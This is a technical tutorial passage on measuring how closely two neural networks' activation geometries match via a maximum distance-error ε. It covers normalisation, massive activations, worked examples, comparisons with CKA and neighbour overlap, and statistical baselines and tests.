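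One remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance before whitening. Another is partial whitening, which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines as a continuous range between no whitening and full whitening. Both assume that low-variance directions contain mostly noise, which may be wrong. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found that the directions separating concepts such as male and female in 17 language models lay disproportionately where variance was low.

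The evidence is indirect because the variance in that study is of the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens, not of the activations. Acharya and colleagues also tested whether whitening with this variance helps carry concepts from one language to another. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, while a version with randomly chosen directions beat it in 51.0%. So even if low-variance directions contain meaning, whitening them doesn't necessarily improve the match.

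### A few very large values

The very large vectors that often appear at the first token are an example of massive activations, which occur in many transformers, on particular tokens and in a few fixed coordinates. A common definition, given in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive and traces their appearance to a single coordinate at the input of one feed-forward block.

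Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the first token's vector in six models. It rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, stayed high through the middle of the network and fell again near the end. The middle layers, a natural choice for a test about meaning, are therefore the most affected by this very long vector.

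The paper also proves that such a vector dominates the whole set. Suppose a text has one token whose vector has length 1,000 and 99 tokens whose vectors have length 10. The squared lengths are 1,000,000 for the first token and 9,900 for the others together, so the direction of the first vector accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length, whichever way the other vectors point.

A massive vector can make relative ε almost meaningless. In an invented example, 999 ordinary vectors lie within 10 of a central point in each network, and one massive vector lies 2,000 from that point. Distances between ordinary vectors are at most 20, and distances to the massive vector are between 1,990 and 2,010. ε is therefore at most 20, or about 1% of the diameter, even if the two networks arrange the ordinary vectors in completely different ways. Dividing by the mean distance is safer here because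 the massive vector is in only 0.2% of pairs and adds only about 4 to the mean.

If a test reads the first token of every text, the two networks' vectors can match for a reason unrelated to the texts. That token's vector often hardly depends on the text, so the vectors for 1,000 texts can form a tight cluster in each network. Testing a neighbouring layer is unlikely to help, because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that a massive token's vector also stays nearly the same across later layers.

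Scaling vectors to unit length doesn't stop a few large coordinates from dominating the comparison. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) examines image models in which outlier tokens have large values in the same coordinates. These tokens have high cosine similarity even when they come from different images, because the shared coordinates determine their direction. A large coordinate with the same value in every vector is harmless, since it cancels in every distance and centring removes it before any rescaling. But a large coordinate that varies between inputs can affect the distances more than hundreds of ordinary neurons.

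A single displaced point can make ε large, and other similarity measures are also sensitive to a small number of displaced points. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of vectors with a copy in which only 2% of the points had moved. As those points moved further, several measures fell almost to zero, including centred kernel alignment (a popular score based on dot products) and two measures based on nearest neighbours.

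The information lost by removing large values depends on whether they belong to a token or to a coordinate. A token that marks the start of a text has no content, so leaving it out is usually safe, but it can change the results. In an erratum, *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that dropping the tokens that mark the start or end of a protein sequence increased the estimated number of dimensions that the representations occupy, although the pattern across layers remained.

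Removing coordinates is riskier because the model may use them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) set the outlier coordinates in the last layer of several language models to zero, and most of the models became much worse at predicting the next token. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. The outlier coordinates seem to make the models more likely to predict frequent words such as "the". If these coordinates dominate the distances, reporting ε both with and without them is more informative than deleting them without saying so.

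Changing the network itself can also prevent a massive vector from forming. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the step that creates it in Llama-3-8B, and the first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as those of other tokens. The model also no longer directed much of its attention to that token, as it usually does. An ε measured after such an intervention describes the altered network.

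### Normalisation in work on word vectors

Researchers who translate words by aligning vector spaces studied these effects before the recent work on language models. Many then attributed poor matches between two languages' word vectors to differences between the languages. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tested whether too little training could be the cause instead. Using fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, they compared fully trained English vectors with Spanish, Arabic and Japanese vectors taken at different stages of training and trained on different amounts of text.

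One of their measures was an approximation of the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which is half the smallest ε that any matching of the two sets can achieve. Another was the correlation between cosine similarities in the two languages. The match improved steadily with longer training and more text, and was still improving after the accuracy of word translation had levelled off.

A control experiment aligned English vectors with other English vectors, so differences between languages couldn't affect the result. Partly trained vectors needed about 0.4 billion training updates before aligning them with fully trained ones matched every frequent test word to itself, and about 0.6 billion before it matched every rare one. With small corpora, even two English spaces failed to match perfectly. Differences between languages still seemed to matter in some cases. Spanish vectors aligned with English better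 than Basque ones did, by 0.291 on a translation score between 0 and 1. Equalising the amount of text, its topics and the word endings reduced this gap to 0.129.

Vulić and colleagues then varied the normalisation of the Spanish vectors. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance to English was much larger with unnormalised vectors than with unit-length ones, especially for rare words very early in training. Part of the increase probably came from a difference in size between the two sets of vectors, because the distance is always at least half the difference between their diameters. Scaling to unit length, centring and scaling again gave slightly better matches overall than scaling once, but slightly larger Gromov-Hausdorff distances late in training. The correlation of cosines was identical for unnormalised and unit-length vectors, since a cosine does not depend on length.

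Xu and Koehn (2021), in *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions*, applied iterative normalisation, a repeated version of this procedure, to BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. They averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, then scaled every resulting vector to unit length and subtracted the mean. They repeated the last two steps because centring changes the lengths and rescaling moves the mean. Five rounds were enough for the vectors to stop changing.

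Unlike ε, their isometry score averages the absolute differences between corresponding squared distances. A lower score means a closer match.

| Vectors compared with English | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German, BERT | 0.518 | 0.106 |
| Arabic, BERT | 0.189 | 0.109 |
| Dutch, BERT | 0.552 | 0.104 |
| German, fastText | 0.109 | 0.128 |
| Arabic, fastText | 0.136 | 0.146 |
| Dutch, fastText | 0.116 | 0.119 |

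Most of the improvement for German and Dutch came from removing a difference in overall spread. Before normalisation, the average cosine similarity between two words was 0.450 in English and 0.709 in German. Since squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, the average squared distances were 1.101 and 0.583. The difference, 0.518, equals the isometry score, so almost every German distance must have been shorter than its English counterpart. Multiplying the German vectors by about 1.37 would have equalised the averages.

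The fastText spaces had similar average cosines from the start, so there was little to correct. Their slightly worse scores are also an effect of scale. For German, the score was 6.5% of the average squared distance before normalisation and 6.4% after.

A large change in the isometry score can also come with only a small change in translation accuracy. For German, the score fell fivefold, while the share of BERT test words translated correctly at the first attempt rose from 85.3% to 86.3% with the better of two search methods.

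*IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea during training. Its training objective also rewards similarity to a fixed English space, after scaling the word vectors in both spaces to unit length, centring them and scaling them again. In one version, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between Ukrainian and English fell from 1.17 to 0.46, and translation accuracy rose from 14.4% to 17.1%. For Bengali, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 16.9% even though the distance, which measures the worst-case mismatch, increased from 0.34 to 0.43.

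### Matching the normalisation to the claim

Klabunde and colleagues classify similarity measures by the transformations that leave their values unchanged, such as rotation, overall scaling and invertible linear maps. This classification is also useful for choosing a normalisation, ideally before computing any ε, so that the result can't influence the choice.

| Claim to test | Normalisation | Differences that the test ignores |
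|---|---|---|
| The networks place inputs at the same distances in the original units | None | Rotation, reflection and shift |
| The sets have the same shape, apart from overall size | One scale factor per set | The above, and overall size |
| The vectors point in the same relative directions from their mean | Centring, then unit length | The above, and the length of each centred vector |
| The sets match once every neuron has equal variance | Standardising each coordinate | Shift and the scale of each neuron, but not rotation |
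| An invertible linear map turns one set into the other | Whitening, with many more inputs than neurons | Shift and every invertible linear map |

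## Computing ε from paired activations

Computing ε takes a few lines of code once the two networks' activation vectors are in matching order. The measure belongs to a family that Klabunde and colleagues describe. Each measure in the family subtracts one network's table of similarities from the other's and summarises the difference as a single number.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure closest to ε. It compares two models' tables of squared distances and accepts the models as matching if the largest entry in the difference between the tables, or the root mean square of that difference, is within a tolerance. Because the distances are squared, the results aren't directly comparable with ε. Changing a distance from 10 to 10.2 adds 4.04 to its square, while changing it from 1 to 1.2 adds 0.44, although both are errors of 0.2.

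### A worked example with five inputs

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons in network A and three in network B, and five inputs produce these activation vectors:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (6, 8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (0, 8, 0) |
| 5 | (5, 0) | (10, 0, 6) |

B doubles every vector in A and also shifts the vector for input 5 six units in a direction that A doesn't have. The steps below scale A to match B, using the ratio of their mean distances.

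```
a = distances between all pairs in A     # 10 numbers
b = distances between all pairs in B     # 10 numbers, same order
c = mean(b) / mean(a)                    # 9.18 / 4.19 = 2.19
error = abs(c * a - b)
epsilon = max(error)                     # 2.83
relative_epsilon = epsilon / mean(b)     # 31%
```

| Pair | Distance in A | A times 2.19 | Distance in B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 6.58 | 6 | 0.58 |
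| 1–3 | 5 | 10.96 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 1–4 | 4 | 8.77 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 1–5 | 5 | 10.96 | 11.66 | 0.70 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 8.77 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 2–4 | 5 | 10.96 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 2–5 | 2 | 4.38 | 7.21 | 2.83 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 6.58 | 6 | 0.58 |
| 3–5 | 4.47 | 9.80 | 10.77 | 0.97 |
| 4–5 | 6.40 | 14.03 | 14.14 | 0.11 |

The pair 2–5 sets ε at 2.83. That is 31% of B's mean distance, or 20% of its diameter.

### The best scale factor

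The smallest possible ε comes from the scale factor c that minimises the largest value of |c·aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ|, where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the distances between inputs i and j in A and B. Equal mean distances don't give this minimum. Each pair's error is a V-shaped function of c, so the maximum over all pairs is convex. It therefore has no false minima, and a simple search works. The best c always lies between the smallest and largest values of bᵢⱼ/aᵢⱼ, which are 2 and 3.61 in the example.

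At the best c, one scaled distance is too long by as much as another is too short. Here the distance 1–3 is too long and 2–5 is too short, so 5c − 10 = 7.21 − 2c. This gives c = 2.46 and ε = 2.29.

| Scale factor | ε | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 7.74 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 1.35 |
| 2.19 (equal means) | 2.83 | 1.15 |
| 2.46 (smallest ε) | 2.29 | 1.71 |

The median of the ratios bᵢⱼ/aᵢⱼ is a better choice of c for finding out what differs than the factor with the smallest ε, because a few displaced inputs barely affect the median. In this example the median is 2, and with c = 2 six of the ten pairs match exactly. The other four all contain input 5, so the source of the mismatch is obvious. With c = 2.46, which gives the smallest ε, every pair has an error.

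### Time, memory and rounding

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n inputs, and each distance takes about d multiplications for a layer of width d. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, that is about two billion multiplications per network, which a laptop can do in seconds. With 100,000 inputs, it is about 20 trillion.

Memory is often the tighter limit. At four bytes per number, the five billion distances between 100,000 inputs take up 20 GB per network, while the activation vectors need only 1.6 GB. To avoid storing all the distances, the program can compute those between one block of 1,000 inputs and another in both networks, update the largest error so far and discard them. If c isn't known in advance, the search for it needs another pass through the blocks for each value tried, unless it uses a sample of pairs instead.

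Fast programs usually compute distances from dot products, using the formula ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, note that a table of dot products contains all the information needed to compute the distances. However, rounding can make the formula inaccurate for short distances. If two vectors of length 1,000 are 0.1 apart, the formula has to recover 0.01 from terms of about a million, and adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart. Centring the vectors first helps if they share a large offset. Otherwise, 64-bit arithmetic or direct subtraction avoids the problem.

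If computing the distances in blocks takes too long, a program can sample pairs at random. A million random pairs are enough for a good estimate of the root mean square error, but they are only 0.02% of the pairs among 100,000 inputs and will probably miss the largest error. The program is more likely to find it by comparing every input with 1,000 random ones, then computing all the distances from the inputs with the largest errors. The result can still be lower than the ε of the full set.

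### Why a sample gives only a lower bound

Adding inputs can raise ε but never lower it, so a measured ε is only a lower bound on ε for the whole input distribution. Theoretical results often concern the whole distribution. For instance, Nelson and colleagues define near-identifiability by a bound that holds for all inputs except a set of probability zero, and contrast this with earlier work that bounds only the average error.

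How ε grows with sample size depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a sample of 100 inputs has on average one pair whose error exceeds 3.7 in absolute value. This threshold rises to 4.8 for 1,000 inputs and 5.6 for 10,000. Rare kinds of input instead make ε jump suddenly. If B badly misplaces one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including such an input.

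An upper bound on ε over all inputs requires an assumption about unseen inputs. Suppose every input's activation vector lies within r of some sampled input's vector in A, and within r of the same sampled input's vector in B. Replacing both members of a pair with their sampled neighbours changes the distance between them by at most 2r in each network, so ε over all inputs is at most the measured ε plus 4r. In a layer with thousands of neurons, r may be nearly as large as a typical distance, in which case the bound is useless.

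The share of pairs whose error exceeds a tolerance is easier to bound. Drawing 2m inputs at random and using each in only one pair gives m independent pairs. If a share p of all possible pairs exceeds the tolerance, the chance that none of the m pairs does is (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. So if no sampled pair exceeds the tolerance, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/m, or 0.2% for 1,500 pairs. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/m.

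The pairs have to be disjoint because one misplaced input can cause large errors in every pair that contains it. A sample of 1,000 inputs forms 499,500 pairs but only 500 disjoint ones, which bound the share of pairs that exceed the tolerance at 0.6%. The scale factor should come from other inputs, since fitting it to the same pairs would understate their errors. The tolerance can come from the same pairs if it is the largest error among all m of them. More than a share p of all pairs can exceed that error only if none of the m sampled pairs were among the worst p, which again has probability (1 − p)ᵐ.

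A serious mismatch can affect only 0.2% of pairs. If one input in a sample of 1,000 is in the wrong place relative to all the others, it affects 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%.

### Maximum, quantile or root mean square

Suppose two networks agree to within 0.1 on all distances between 999 inputs, but the distances from one further input to the others all differ by 10 between the networks. Adding this input raises ε from at most 0.1 to 10. The 99th percentile of the errors stays at or below 0.1, because the outlier affects only 0.2% of pairs, but the 99.9th percentile rises to 10. The root mean square error rises to at most 0.46.

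Real networks can have inputs of this kind. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes "dominant datapoints" in wide or deep networks. Their activation vectors point in similar directions but differ in length, so they are typically far from one another and from those of other inputs. They also dominate the table of dot products. If two networks have different dominant datapoints, or scale their vectors by different amounts, a few inputs could determine ε.

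A high percentile or the root mean square describes the typical match better than the maximum does, and neither tends to grow with the sample as the maximum does. But either can be small even when one pair has a large error. For N pairs, the maximum can be up to √N times the root mean square, or about 707 times for 1,000 inputs (499,500 pairs). Theorems about near-isometries usually need the maximum because they assume that the inequality holds for every pair.

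It is therefore worth reporting all three figures and checking which inputs occur in the worst pairs. An input that keeps appearing may be faulty, such as a truncated text. But if it is valid and the networks represent it differently, deleting it would remove a real finding.

Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest another way to limit the influence of extreme distances. They set every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1, and scale those in between linearly. They argue that noise makes very short distances unreliable, and that differences among very long ones may be peculiar to an individual brain or training run. With an upper threshold of 30, distances of 40 and 50 would both become 1, so the difference between them would not count. An ε computed after this step tests only medium distances.

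### Representational similarity analysis

In its simplest form, representational similarity analysis correlates the two lists of distances, using either the distances themselves (Pearson) or their ranks (Spearman). In the five-input example, the Pearson correlation is 0.90.

Pearson correlation doesn't change if we multiply all the distances in one network by a positive number or add a constant to them. Unlike multiplying, adding a constant changes the shape. For example, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle, while one with sides 13, 14 and 15 is nearly equilateral. The correlation between their sides is exactly 1, yet ε is 10 without rescaling. Even when we multiply the smaller triangle's sides by the best scale factor, 3.5, ε is 2.5, or 17% of the larger triangle's diameter.

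However many inputs are used, squared distances in A and B can correlate perfectly even when the distances themselves differ greatly. Suppose B copies A but adds to each input's vector a component of length s, orthogonal to A's vectors and to the other added components. Every squared distance then grows by 2s², so the correlation is perfect. For s = 100, distances of 1 and 10 in A become 141.4 and 141.8 in B.

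Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a simplified mathematical model of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related inputs similar vectors. They compared learners trained with two different objectives. With about 17 billion training examples, the learners ordered the distances among eight test inputs identically in 94 of 96 comparisons. With 64 times as many examples, the largest difference in squared distance in the median comparison was still 0.348 times the mean squared distance.

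The pretrained models they tested didn't differ in this smooth way. They compared 136 pairs of vision and language models by fitting a straight line from one model's squared distances to the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch in a typical pair of models. Most of the remaining mismatch therefore came from irregular differences across pairs of inputs, which lower the correlation as well as raising ε.

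### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares tables of dot products. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* introduced it for comparing networks. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, with one row per input, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Harvey and colleagues describe CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale.

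CKA equals 1 exactly when one scale factor makes all the distances match, which is also when the smallest ε is 0. When the match is imperfect, CKA can be close to 1 even though ε is large. In the five-input example, CKA is 0.98, but ε is 25% of the mean distance even with the best scale factor. The directions in which the vectors vary most contribute most to CKA, and the networks agree on two of the three directions in B.

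A small ε limits how low CKA can fall, and the limit depends on the number of directions in which the vectors vary. If the vectors spread evenly over p directions and most distances are close to the diameter, CKA is at least about √(1 − 4pr²), where r is ε divided by the diameter. For 100 directions, this lower bound is about 0.98 when r is 1%, but it drops to 0 when r is 5%.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

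Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in networks A and B, the overlap is the mean of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|/k over all inputs. Jaccard similarity, a variant in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, divides by |N_A(i) ∪ N_B(i)|, the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets, instead of k. If the networks share five of ten neighbours for an input, its overlap is 0.5 but its Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33.

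For k = 1, the overlap in the five-input example is 4/5 because only input 2's nearest neighbour changes, from input 5 in A to input 1 in B.

ε can be much smaller even when the networks share no nearest neighbours. Suppose six inputs are all 10 apart in both networks, except for three pairs that are 9.9 apart. In A those pairs are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and in B they are 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1. ε is 0.1, or 1% of the diameter, but no input keeps its nearest neighbour. The correlation between the distances is −0.25, while CKA is 0.9995. ε is small and CKA is high because all the distances are nearly equal, so almost any pairing of the inputs would score well.

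Two distances keep their order if they differ by more than 2ε, so an input keeps the same k nearest neighbours if its k-th and (k+1)-th nearest distances differ by more than 2ε. Shi and colleagues state this condition for squared distances.

Such gaps can be tiny. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) examines the five nearest neighbours of each particle in a dataset at three points in time. The smallest gap between the distances to a particle's fifth and sixth neighbours was about 0.000004, so the neighbour sets were all guaranteed to stay the same only if no particle moved by more than about 0.000001. Because a single particle can set the limit in this way, it is more useful for networks to report the share of inputs whose gap exceeds 2ε than to require every gap to exceed it.

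You et al. combine neighbour overlap with a test of whether distances match. They divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile, which is less sensitive to outliers than the diameter. They then give each shared neighbour a weight that falls as the ratio between its two distances moves away from 1. At a moderate setting, a 1% mismatch reduces the weight from 1 to about 0.37. Across vision and language models, stricter settings lowered the scores and made them rise less with model size. Larger models can therefore share more neighbours without their distances to those neighbours matching as closely.

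Overlap also depends on sample size, but it falls as the sample grows, whereas ε rises. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance also falls, from 0.039 to 0.0006. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared sets of 1,024 and about a million items and found that the link between overlap and a language model's performance was weaker in the larger set. Overlap stayed nearly stable when Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, for example from 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs to 100 among 10,000.

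## Judging whether the measured ε is small

In the six-input example, all the distances were nearly equal, so ε was only 1% of the diameter even though no input kept its nearest neighbour. Distances between random points in a high-dimensional space are also nearly equal, so two unrelated sets of activation vectors can look almost isometric. A relative ε of 8% may therefore indicate a close match for one pair of layers but be no smaller than chance would produce for another.

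### Why unrelated sets look almost isometric

Suppose every vector has d coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that its expected squared length is 1. The difference between two such vectors has d independent coordinates, each with variance 2/d. The squared distance is the sum of their squares, which has mean 2 and variance 8/d, so for large d it is usually close to 2. A small change in a squared distance near 2 changes the distance by about that amount divided by 2√2. The distance therefore has a mean of about √2, or 1.41, and a standard deviation of about √(8/d)/(2√2) = 1/√d.

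For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is roughly 1% of the mean. If two sets of 1,000 vectors are drawn independently and paired in any order, corresponding distances differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of √2/64, or about 0.022. The largest of the 499,500 differences is typically about 4.9 standard deviations, so ε is about 0.11, or 8% of a typical distance. Every pairing gives a similar ε, and even the worst can't raise it far above 0.15, because that is roughly the gap between the longest distance in one set and the shortest in the other.

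CKA has the same weakness. Gröger and colleagues give its expected value for two independent sets of n such vectors as d/(d + n − 1), which is 0.80 for 1,000 vectors of width 4,096. Correlating the two lists of distances is safer because a correlation doesn't depend on the mean distance. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between unrelated sets stayed near zero at every width.

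Real activations rarely spread evenly over all the dimensions of a layer, so the figure of 8% doesn't apply to them. The participation ratio (PR) estimates how many directions the variance is spread over. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes. It is d when all the variances are equal, and close to 1 when one direction holds nearly all the variance. For normally distributed vectors, the standard deviation of the distances is about 0.71/√PR times their mean. If one direction holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest evenly, the PR is about 4, and the standard deviation is about a third of the mean instead of 1%.

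The next table applies the calculation above to two independent sets of 1,000 vectors that spread evenly over fewer directions.

| Directions | ε | Share of a typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.34 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.7 | about 50% |

A measured ε of 20% would be worse than chance in the first row and much better than chance in the last. A researcher can't use the layer's width to determine which row applies, so they have to compute the baseline from the activations.

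### Null baselines

The simplest baseline shuffles the pairing. The researcher matches each xᵢ with a randomly chosen yⱼ, recomputes ε and repeats this many times. Shuffling preserves each set's dimensions, clusters and outliers, and removes only the correspondence between the two sets. It takes little compute because it just reorders distances that the program has already computed. If the original test searched for the scale factor with the smallest ε, each shuffle needs a new search.

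Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which isn't true of, for example, ten sentences from each of 100 documents. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, either within groups or of whole groups. Restricted shuffles can also make the baseline harder to beat. If we shuffle sentences only within their topic, two networks that agree only on the topics will do no better than the baseline.

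A second baseline replaces each network's activations with random vectors drawn independently from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. The random vectors occupy the same directions as the real activations and vary as much in each, but they lack the clusters and outliers. If shuffled activations give a much larger ε than the random vectors do, a few extreme inputs probably determine the shuffled result.

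The covariance estimate needs many inputs, for much the same reason that whitening does. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, vectors that spread evenly over all 4,096 directions seem to have a participation ratio of only about 800. Random vectors drawn from the estimated covariance have an ε of about 17% of a typical distance instead of 8%, so a chance-level match looks like a good one. The error is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance.

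Neither baseline controls for similarity that comes from the inputs and the architecture. To control for it, the researcher can run the correctly paired inputs through untrained copies of both networks with random weights. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) did this for 79 architectures, alongside baselines made from image pixels and random noise, and found that the untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance. By contrast, when Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise to unrelated random networks, CKA was no higher than with shuffled pairing. The results may differ because images have structure that can survive random weights, while noise has little structure to begin with.

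Untrained networks can even match each other more closely than trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 before and after training. In the middle layers, the untrained versions were more similar by both CKA and a Procrustes measure. Yet related words did not cluster significantly in any of 20 tests on the untrained models. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that training can add meaningful structure while making two networks' overall geometry less similar. An ε above the untrained baseline is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned nothing in common.

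### How small ε can realistically be

Baselines show how large ε is when the two networks' activations are unrelated. A researcher also needs to know how small ε gets when the networks are as alike as can be expected. Researchers who study similarity scores call this reference value a ceiling, although for ε it is a low value.

Training the same architecture again from another random seed gives one such ceiling. An ε of 12% between networks A and B is impressive if two training runs of A have an ε of 10% between them, but not if they have an ε of 1%. Ideally the researcher retrains both networks, since one may vary more between seeds than the other.

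*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten copies of a GPT model for each of three training objectives and correlated the distance matrices of all 45 pairs of copies within each objective. Each copy appears in nine pairs, so the 45 correlations aren't independent, and treating them as if they were would have made the ceiling look more precise than it was. The study therefore estimated the ceiling's uncertainty by leaving out one copy at a time.

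A measured ε can be expressed as a fraction of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. Suppose ε is 40% with shuffled pairing (the baseline), 22% between networks A and B, and 10% between two seeds of A (the ceiling). The result for A and B is then 18 of the 30 percentage points, or 60%, of the way to the ceiling. This fraction is unstable when the baseline and ceiling are close. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compared speech models that had switched from one language to another, and its ceiling came from comparing separate models trained on the same language. In some early layers, the gap between baseline and ceiling was so small that the results were too variable to show a pattern, so one experiment used only the baseline.

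Ceilings also help to explain why a score changes. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour overlap between vision and language models dropped on larger image sets. The drop hardly appeared between language models that differed only in their seed, so high overlap was still possible with the larger sample. The drop therefore came from differences between vision and language models that the seed pairs didn't have.

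Resampling the inputs provides another baseline for ε and requires no training. Xu and Koehn's word vectors, for instance, were averages over many sentences. A researcher could average each word's vectors over two separate sets of sentences in the same model, then compute ε between the two sets of averages. For single sentences, the researcher could compare the originals with paraphrases. If changing the sentences within one network alters distances by 6%, a 5% difference between two networks is hard to interpret as a difference in what they represent.

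Resampling can also show how much ε between A and B varies from sample to sample, but only if it draws new inputs. The bootstrap draws from the original sample with replacement, so at a fixed scale factor it can't produce an ε above the original one. Every pair in a bootstrap sample is either a pair from the original sample or two copies of the same input, which are at distance zero in both networks.

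### Testing for any relation

A permutation test compares the measured ε with the shuffled baseline, and can reject the hypothesis that the two sets of activation vectors have no relation beyond their separate statistics. The version below adapts Gröger and colleagues' procedure to ε, where a low value indicates a match.

```
observed = epsilon(A, B)
repeat 999 times:
    shuffle the order of the inputs in B
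    store epsilon(A, shuffled B)      # same scaling method
count = number of stored values <= observed
p = (1 + count) / 1000
```

If no shuffle gives an ε as small as the real pairing, p is 0.001. Adding 1 to the count treats the real pairing as one of the possible orders, so p is never zero. Gröger and colleagues suggest about 200 shuffles for screening many comparisons and 1,000 to 10,000 for a main result. A study that compares many pairs of networks also has to correct for the number of tests, since one in 20 unrelated pairs would otherwise pass at the 5% level.

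Their calibrated score measures how far a result exceeds chance. For a similarity score s with a maximum of 1, it is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where only about 5% of shuffles score above τ, and negative results are set to 0. For −ε, whose maximum is 0, the calibrated score becomes 1 − ε/τ, where only about 5% of shuffles give an ε below τ. If τ is 40% and ε is 25%, the score is 0.375.

A single misplaced input can determine ε, so a high p-value for ε alone doesn't show that two networks are unrelated. The root mean square error is a better statistic for detecting weak relations.

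### Testing for a close match

To show that ε is small, the researcher needs an equivalence test, because rejecting the hypothesis of "no relation" isn't enough. The equivalence test's null hypothesis is that ε is at least some tolerance ε₀, so rejecting it is evidence that ε is below ε₀.

For a fixed list of inputs, no statistics are necessary because ε is a known number that either is or isn't below ε₀. Over a whole input distribution, a sample can't rule out a rare pair with a larger error, so the researcher has to test something weaker, such as the hypothesis that at least 1% of pairs have an error above ε₀. This can use the disjoint pairs from the previous section:

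1. Fix ε₀ and the permitted share of pairs, and take the scale factor from other inputs.
2. Draw 1,000 new inputs and form 500 pairs, using each input once.
3. Count the pairs whose error exceeds ε₀.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the 95% upper confidence bound on their share is below 1%. With 500 pairs, that allows at most one error above ε₀.

The smallest sample that can pass is 299 pairs with no error above ε₀, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Failing the test doesn't prove that the networks differ, because the sample may be too small. To show that they differ, the researcher needs a lower confidence bound above 1% on the share of pairs with error above ε₀.

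Shi and colleagues used a similar design to test whether training reliably produces matching networks. They fixed a tolerance in advance, trained many networks, and counted how many disjoint pairs of runs matched within that tolerance. They called agreement reliable if the 95% lower bound on the share of matching pairs exceeded 0.9, unreliable if the upper bound was below 0.8, and undecided otherwise. Even if every pair matches, reaching a lower bound of 0.9 takes 29 pairs, or 58 trained networks, so the method suits small models better than large ones.

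### Choosing the tolerance

The researcher should choose ε₀ before computing any error with the real pairing, because afterwards they can always find a tolerance that the result meets. The intended use is the best guide. For example, if a conclusion depends on the order of distances that differ by 10% of the mean, ε₀ should be below half that gap, or 5% of the mean. The researcher could also use the ε between two seeds, provided it comes from the same number of inputs.

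Running the test on shuffled data can show that a tolerance is too generous without revealing the real result. Even 5% is too generous for the 4,096-dimensional sets above. It is 3.2 standard deviations of the difference between two distances, so only about 0.14% of pairs exceed it, and the sets would usually pass the 500-pair test despite being unrelated. The tolerance has to be tight enough that shuffled data clearly fail the same test.

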